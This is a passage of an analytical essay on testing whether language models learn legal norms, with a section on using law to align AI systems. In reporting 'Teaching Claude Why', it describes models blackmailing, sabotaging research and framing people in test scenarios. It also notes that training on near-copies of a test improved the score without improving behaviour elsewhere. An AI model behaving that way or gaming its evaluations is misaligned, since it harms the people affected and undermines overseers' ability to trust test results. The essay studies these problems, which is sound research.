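| LexGuard | 84% | 26% | 50% | 89% |

The 74% is less encouraging alongside the 6%, because a model that changes its answer nearly every time will also change it when it should. The paper's basic definition of the 74% score also counts any change, even to a wrong answer. Asking the model to reason made almost no difference, so longer explanations did not help it ignore what was irrelevant.

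The 6% is less alarming than it looks because an answer counted as unchanged only if the model named exactly the same provisions as before, and many of the additions were meant to mislead it. After these additions, GPT-5.2 still had an F1 of 0.40, so it usually kept some of the right provisions. The test measures resistance to manipulation more than whether a stray detail in an ordinary case would affect the result.

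LexGuard did better on every measure, but half of the misleading additions still succeeded. Chen and colleagues also limit it to statutes and leave case law and open-textured rules for later work. LexGuard's logic program could check whether a restriction on speech has a basis in national law, but nobody has written down the conditions under which a burden on prison staff outweighs a prisoner's interest in his documents.

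In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) instead added harmless text to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions. Accuracy generally fell when they surrounded the questions with sentences about beautiful scenery, and it also fell when they added typing errors. However, they tested only three small, older models, and 100 questions are too few to measure such effects precisely.

### A comparison with human judges

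These studies compare models with an ideal that people may not meet either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting crimes by another army. The appeal was about whether the law required his support to be specifically directed at those crimes.

The original experimenters had varied the precedent and the defendant's character. The precedent supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and publicly mocked the tribunal. The precedent is legally relevant, though the judges did not have to follow it. The defendant's later conduct should not matter, although a judge might see remorse as evidence of his earlier intentions.

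Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 25 times for each of the four combinations. It worked from summaries of the longest documents because they exceeded its input limit. The table shows how often the model and the judges upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports overturning it | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
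|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

GPT-4o responded to the precedent but not significantly to the defendant's character, whereas the judges did the reverse. Tests on many other models largely confirmed the result for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o still upheld the conviction about three times in four when the precedent favoured overturning it, so it leaned towards the trial court whichever outcome the precedent favoured. The sample of judges was small, and their apparent tendency to go against precedent was not statistically significant.

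Posner and Saran then asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three of the combinations and 17 for the fourth. The model had taken account of the precedent when it decided the case itself, but its forecast was almost the same for all four combinations. It may have relied on the fact that appeal courts usually uphold convictions. GPT-5.4 may have done something similar in the Article 10 study, where it was instructed to forecast the Court's decision and the Court had found a violation in most of the real cases.

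### Persuasive advocates and false authorities

The Court also has to assess arguments from both sides, who rely on earlier judgments and national law. A model that reasons well should respond to good arguments and genuine authorities but not accept a claim just because it sounds convincing.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested the response to arguments. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of various models, including some of the advocates, decided who should win. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so it should have won about half the time if the arguments made no difference. For two advocates with *m*₁ and *m*₂ wins in *n* trials, the persuadability score is

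*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

A score of 0 means that the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means that one always won. Scores between the strongest and weakest advocates ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, so the stronger one won 63% to just over 90% of the time. For the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the stronger advocate won 66% to 79% of the time.

Some difference between advocates is appropriate, because a better argument should be more likely to succeed. But the differences remained about as large when the advocates received a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that the models were also responding to how the advocates presented their points. A low score is not always good. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest score when run with minimal reasoning, and Suttle and Lillis warn that a model may seem hard to persuade because it cannot distinguish a strong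 argument from a weak one.

Models handled false authorities much worse. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect each other, for example whether a later act repeals an earlier one. Models answered from memory, with the true legal texts, and with texts altered to point to a wrong answer, for example by changing a date or the scope of a rule. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading. The team ran the same comparison on medical exam questions.

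| Model and subject | From memory | With true sources | With altered sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EU law | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, EU law | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medicine | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, medicine | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |

Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so the altered texts led the models to particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Gemini gave wrong answers to at least four-fifths of the legal questions it had answered correctly from memory once it saw the altered sources.

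Molfetta and colleagues think that law is especially vulnerable because so much of it depends on citing authority. GPT-OSS's results fit this explanation, but Gemini did almost as badly in medicine. The test is also harsh, because a lawyer given a convincing but false copy of a regulation might well rely on it too, at least until she could look up the original, which these models could not do. The models are also older, and the multiple-choice format did not let them explain any doubts.

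The result still matters for human rights cases, which usually contain conflicting statements from national authorities. In *Tergek*, GPT-5.4 dismissed the Constitutional Court's decision as formulaic and gave weight to the Turkish judge who had ruled for the prisoner. The Strasbourg Court instead deferred to the Constitutional Court, because that court had weighed the competing interests in detail. A model has to assess an authority's reasons in this way to determine how far to rely on that authority.

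### How much a violation is worth

When the Court finds a violation, it can award money for suffering and other non-financial harm. It has no published formula and decides what is fair in the circumstances. Pu and colleagues used these awards to test whether models could estimate an amount from the facts and the list of violated Articles.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, amount only | €25,400 |
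| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | €16,300 |
| Always predicting the median award | €11,000 |
| Best prompted language model (Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning first) | €10,800 |
| CatBoost, a decision-tree method trained on past awards | €9,900 |

GPT-5.4's average error fell by more than a third when a prompt designed with a legal expert's help guided it through the relevant considerations. Even with this prompt, it was much less accurate than guessing the median award every time, regardless of the facts. The same approach made a larger Qwen model's predictions worse.

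Predicting awards is only partly a test of legal reasoning. Several amounts may be defensible on the same facts, and Pu and colleagues say their benchmark measures how well a prediction fits the Court's practice, not whether it is legally correct. About a third of the test cases ended with no award, often for reasons that appear only in passages the models did not receive. A few very large awards also strongly affect the average error.

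The mistakes in cases with many applicants are more revealing. In a case with 90 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, or €5,000 each, and the Court awarded €12,500. In another with 195 applicants, it predicted €1.5 million and the Court awarded €7,500. The Court does not calculate its awards by multiplying the harm by the number of people who suffered it, though that would be a sensible approach. Pu and colleagues report that the models' reasoning often looked plausible even when the amount was far off, so a reader who did not know the Court's practice would have had no reason to doubt it.

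### Whether the reasons produced the answer

Even a good written argument may not be what led the model to its answer. In the Article 10 study, GPT-5.4 generated an average of 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the instructions, which was always longer than the answer itself. OpenAI releases at most a short summary of this reasoning, and with the basic instructions the summary was empty half the time. Raina and colleagues assessed only the final answer and compared the hidden part to a student's notes in an exam. That is reasonable for judging an argument, but their ratings therefore concern its plausibility, not its faithfulness to how the model reached its answer.

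Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are faithful, without seeing its internal reasoning, by changing the reason it gives and checking whether its decisions change. Posner and Saran did this with precedent. In the original version of their experiment, GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, and changing the precedent changed how often it upheld the conviction, so the explanations were at least partly faithful. In a later version, the instructions said that real judges are influenced by sympathy and told the model to consider it. The precedent then made no significant difference to the decisions, but the model still referred to it in 89% of its explanations.

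Suttle and Lillis noticed that their models occasionally reasoned in favour of one party and then named the other as the winner, though they did not count how often this happened in their 24,000 trials.

The same method would work on *Tergek*. GPT-5.4's main reason for predicting a violation was that nobody had examined the content of the printouts. Researchers could rewrite the facts so that staff had read all 61 pages and found coded messages in them. If the model still predicted a violation, the missing examination could not have decided its original answer.

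Human judges would not always pass such a test. The defendant's character affected the federal judges' decisions in the war crimes case, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons for upholding the conviction but voted to overturn it, perhaps because they had only an hour to decide. GPT-4o did not make that mistake in any of its 100 decisions.

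## What the findings mean for specifying values through legal text

Whether a model has learned a norm or only a pattern in past decisions also matters outside the courts, because some lawyers and computer scientists want to use law to guide how AI systems in general behave. Developers now rely mostly on documents they write themselves, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys an alternative called legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Unlike regulation of AI companies, legal alignment uses the law to guide the system's own actions. For example, a system that builds websites would not use copyrighted photographs without permission, even if copyright law places no duty on the system itself.

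### Why use law

Much of law's appeal is that legislatures and courts in democracies work largely in public, and people can challenge both the rules and their application. People have far less say over the constitution a company writes for its AI. Kolt and colleagues also value the detail that law gains from real disputes. Courts must decide what a general word means for particular facts, and later courts can build on the answer. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidance on a principle such as fairness amounted to a few short scenarios by comparison. Law also has methods for resolving conflicts between values, including proportionality. The researchers describe legal compliance as a lower bound and don't claim that law covers everything an AI system should do.

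In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) goes further and argues that judging and AI alignment (making AI systems act on human values) have the same structure. A judge extends patterns in past cases to a new one, much as a model extends patterns in its training data. When several extensions fit the past equally well, a judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy, and a model needs some equivalent. The law guides these choices through general rules and precedents, and Caputo argues that each depends on the other. In Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, cases are needed to settle what counts as a vehicle. But cases are little help without a principle for deciding which similarities matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of reasoning by analogy, came to accept the need for such a principle in an article arguing that the AI of the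 time could not think like a lawyer.

Without such a principle, the court-prediction models extended patterns from past cases with some success, but they had no basis for excluding irrelevant similarities, such as a shared stock sentence about the applicant's lawyer.

### Three uses of legal text

Developers could use legal text to train a model on outcomes, to instruct it, or to teach it methods of interpretation. These uses cut across the survey's categories, but the evidence from Strasbourg bears on each differently.

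Training on outcomes means showing a model the facts and results of many cases and adjusting it until its answers match. Neither paper proposes relying on court outcomes alone, but common alignment methods have a similar structure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Nobody has to define "helpful", so the model must infer it from their choices. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, replaces the human reviewers with a second model that compares answers using written principles. The original principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The second model is given these principles, but the model being trained receives only a score as its reward, so a written norm can still reach it as a set of outcomes.

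Instruction means giving a model the rules and precedents in words, either in its prompt or through a tool that looks them up. Raina and colleagues did this when they gave GPT-5.4 the steps of the Article 10 test.

The remaining use applies legal methods of interpretation to instructions that are not law. Kolt and colleagues imagine a system whose developer has told it to "respect privacy" and whose user asks who is behind an anonymous social media account. The system could compare the request with similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose. Any written specification will need some method of this kind. Anthropic accepts in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that no document can anticipate every value that might arise in millions of conversations.

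### What the argument assumes

The proposal depends on four claims:

1. Legal texts contain norms that an AI system ought to follow.
2. The material developers take from those texts still conveys the norms.
3. A system that trains on this material, or receives it as instructions, comes to decide by the norms.
4. The system keeps deciding by them in situations unlike those in the material.

The court-prediction studies mainly test whether a model trained on legal material learns to apply its norms. They give reasons to doubt this when the material consists of facts and outcomes, because a model can get the same score by using a surface cue as by applying a norm. The studies have no bearing on whether an AI system ought to follow the Convention.

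The findings also cast doubt on whether such material conveys the norms at all. Caputo regards the detailed facts in judgments as context that can enrich the meaning of a decision, which is true for a lawyer who also reads the court's reasons. A model that receives only the facts and the result doesn't have those reasons to guide it. If the drafter already knew the result when writing the facts, the model may learn the drafter's emphasis instead of the norms.

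### Two models that agree about the past

Suppose a developer wants a content moderation system to respect freedom of expression, and trains two models on 200 past cases. In every case, the authorities could have achieved their aim with a milder measure, and the court found a violation. Model A learns to answer "violation" every time. Model B learns to apply a proportionality test, which considers whether the aim justified the restriction and whether a milder measure would have worked. Both models get all 200 cases right, so training that rewards only correct answers doesn't favor B, and A's rule is much simpler to learn.

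In a new case, someone has posted a long criticism of a private individual, including his home address and a call for readers to go there at night. A court orders the website to remove the address but not the criticism. Model B classifies this restriction as justified because it protects the man from serious danger and leaves the author free to criticise him. Model A outputs "violation". A moderation system built on A would leave the address online, and the developer could not have predicted this from A's perfect record.

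Real data would usually expose a rule as crude as A's. Among the Article 10 cases on which Raina and colleagues reported results, 23% ended without a violation, so A would have made many mistakes. A subtler shortcut is harder to catch. If a shortcut and the norm give different answers in a share *d* of cases, the probability that *n* randomly chosen cases include no disagreement is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d* is 1%, there is about a 13% chance that 200 random cases include none on which the models disagree. On average, two of the 200 would separate the models, and getting both wrong would lower accuracy by only one percentage point. A developer would need 299 random cases to be 95% sure of including at least one disagreement. A single case written for the purpose, such as the one about the address, can separate the models. More past cases would not help if the disputes on which the models disagree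 never reach the court.

### When the model receives the norm

A model instructed to apply proportionality doesn't have to infer it from results, so most of the evidence about leakage and surface cues does not apply to it. It could still apply the norm shallowly, as GPT-5.4 did in *Tergek* when it went through the steps but overlooked the burden on prison staff. Instructions can require a model to consider that burden, but they cannot easily specify how much weight to give it in every case.

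Instruction also makes changes in the law easier to handle. Kolt and colleagues see it as an advantage of legal rules that legislatures and courts keep them up to date. A developer can replace an outdated rule in a prompt, whereas a model trained on past outcomes has learned from decisions made under the old rule and may need retraining. However, the system must have the right text. The models that Molfetta and colleagues tested often followed altered versions of EU laws, so a system that looks up legislation would need a source that outsiders cannot change. It would also have to decide which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the country where the system, its developer, its user or the people its actions affect are located.

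Borrowing methods of interpretation raises another problem, because lawyers disagree about them. Textualists focus on the ordinary meaning of the words, while purposivists ask what the rule is meant to achieve. In the example of the anonymous account, a textualist might allow the search because it uses only public information, which is arguably not private. A purposivist might refuse because the instruction exists to protect people from exposure. Kolt and colleagues treat the interpretive method as a design decision. But if the developer chooses the method, the answer no longer comes entirely from a public institution, which weakens one of the main reasons for using law.

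Caputo's proposal could reduce this problem. AI tools would draft rules and examples that illustrate them, and people would respond to both. Someone might accept a rule in general but reject one of its applications, which would show where the rule needs revision. The aim is to teach a model which features matter across cases as well as how to resolve each one. The court-prediction studies hardly test this approach, since most of their models received no reasons.

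### Training on written principles

Evidence from outside law suggests that reasons make a difference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where the model acts as an agent and can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of text.

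| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows both show the model refusing. The main difference is that the responses in the third row also discuss why, which reduced misbehaviour from 15% to 3%. To produce these responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The responses may therefore have differed in other ways, such as having a more cautious tone. Even so, this is the closest available comparison between training on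 outcomes and training on reasoned judgments, and training on reasoned judgments worked better.

The advice examples are more relevant to whether a norm carries over to new situations, because in them the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model has to act. They worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Much of the effect came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

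Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, a problem also familiar from court prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had not been trained on near-copies of the test.

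Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They worried that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. Across their experimental models, those that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less, which they interpret as evidence that the models had partly internalised the content. But some models had trained on more text than others, and that alone could have improved both recall and behaviour. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", so they may have learned some of the content as a description of Claude rather than a guide to their own conduct.

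Other researchers at Anthropic are less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which show only that training can carry over when the data are good. OpenAI shares the concern. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes an essay by the company's Jakub Pachocki that calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

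Some evidence points the other way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked in longer conversations, on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used. However, each method targeted a problem that researchers already knew how to measure, whereas a constitution or treaty also has to guide a system through problems nobody has thought of.

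None of these experiments used human rights law. Anthropic wrote its constitution, including the explanations in it, for an AI system, so a model might learn less from a treaty or judgment written for governments and lawyers.

### Whether human rights law fits AI systems

The Convention binds states, so it is unclear what it would require of an AI system. A newspaper can reject a reader's letter for no particular reason, but a state that bans the letter has to show that the ban was lawful and necessary. An AI system with the duties of a state might have to justify every refusal to write something, while the Convention would require almost nothing directly of one with the duties of a private citizen. Kolt and colleagues reply that legal duties depend on roles, so a system in a government agency would follow different rules from one that buys groceries. This works well for the agency's system,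 but someone first has to decide which role a general-purpose assistant has, and the Convention offers little guidance on that.

Court decisions are also a poor sample of the situations an AI system will meet. Most applications to Strasbourg never lead to a judgment on the merits, and many other restrictions lead to no complaint at all, often because nobody thinks them unreasonable. Kolt and colleagues count it as a strength that courts test law in real disputes, and these disputes do help show where the limits of a right lie. But a model that learns only from their outcomes may treat any restriction as suspect, as Model A does. Developers could add ordinary, uncontroversial cases, but they would have to label those cases themselves.

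Law also permits many wrongs, such as most lies to friends, which is why Kolt and colleagues call it a lower bound. The problem is worse for outcomes under the Convention, because the Court allows states some discretion. "No violation" can mean only that a restriction was within that discretion, even if it was unwise or unfair. A model trained on these labels as examples of good conduct would learn to treat conduct the Court merely tolerates as conduct it recommends.

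Some laws even require people to do wrong, as laws supporting slavery did. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with such laws, and suggest international human rights as a possible check on domestic law. They recognise the danger of letting AI systems choose which laws to follow. A human rights treaty narrows that choice, but someone still has to interpret the treaty.

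A system might also obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems might be able to adopt Hart's internal point of view and treat law as a standard for their own conduct, instead of just avoiding penalties. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a system accepts law in this way, but they can test whether it exploits loopholes.

The last objection is that judges disagree, so there may be no single norm to learn. Kolt and colleagues answer that every set of rules in ordinary language is ambiguous, including the ones AI companies write, and that law at least has procedures for settling disputes. Those procedures are a good reason to prefer law to a list of vague principles, but they don't make a single outcome label more informative. A model can learn more from a five-to-two decision if the training data include the votes and both sides'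 reasons. Using one AI reviewer to apply a norm would make the results more consistent, but Caputo warns that it could also lose the range of meanings that different people find in the same words.

### Testing whether a model has learned a norm

The most useful tests would change one detail at a time, as in the experiments with the invented benefit. In the case about the home address, the model's answer should change if the court also orders the criticism removed, but not if only the website's name changes. If a model answered 59 randomly chosen pairs of this kind correctly, researchers could be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 5% of similar pairs.

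Proportionality has no exact threshold, but researchers can test whether a model's answer moves in the right direction when the facts change. They could describe the prison in *Tergek* with twenty officers to check the mail, then five, then one. As the burden on each officer grows, the model should become more likely to classify the restriction as proportionate, or at least no less likely. Experts would not need to agree on the number of officers at which the answer should change.

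Researchers could also change the rule they give an instructed model, for example by using a fictional treaty under which a restriction stands unless the applicant proves it unnecessary. A model that applies the text should then find fewer violations in close cases, while the findings of a model that repeats the Court's usual results would hardly change.

None of this shows that a norm guides a system's behavior when nobody asks it a legal question. Kolt and colleagues therefore want tests in which systems carry out tasks, to see whether they notice legally relevant facts and check whether an action is lawful. The same dispute could be presented as a legal question, as a request for advice, and as a job moderating the website. If a model explains proportionality correctly but then deletes the author's whole account, it can describe the norm but has not followed it.

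Reading a model's written reasoning will not establish whether it relies on legal reasoning or surface cues, because models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity may help, but changes in behaviour across matched pairs are easier to interpret.

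Developers could also spoil the tests by training on similar pairs, as Anthropic's experience with near-copies shows. Researchers should therefore keep whole areas of law out of training. They could train a model on cases about newspapers and protests, then test it on cases about prisoners' mail. If it still passed, patterns specific to newspapers or protests could not explain the result.
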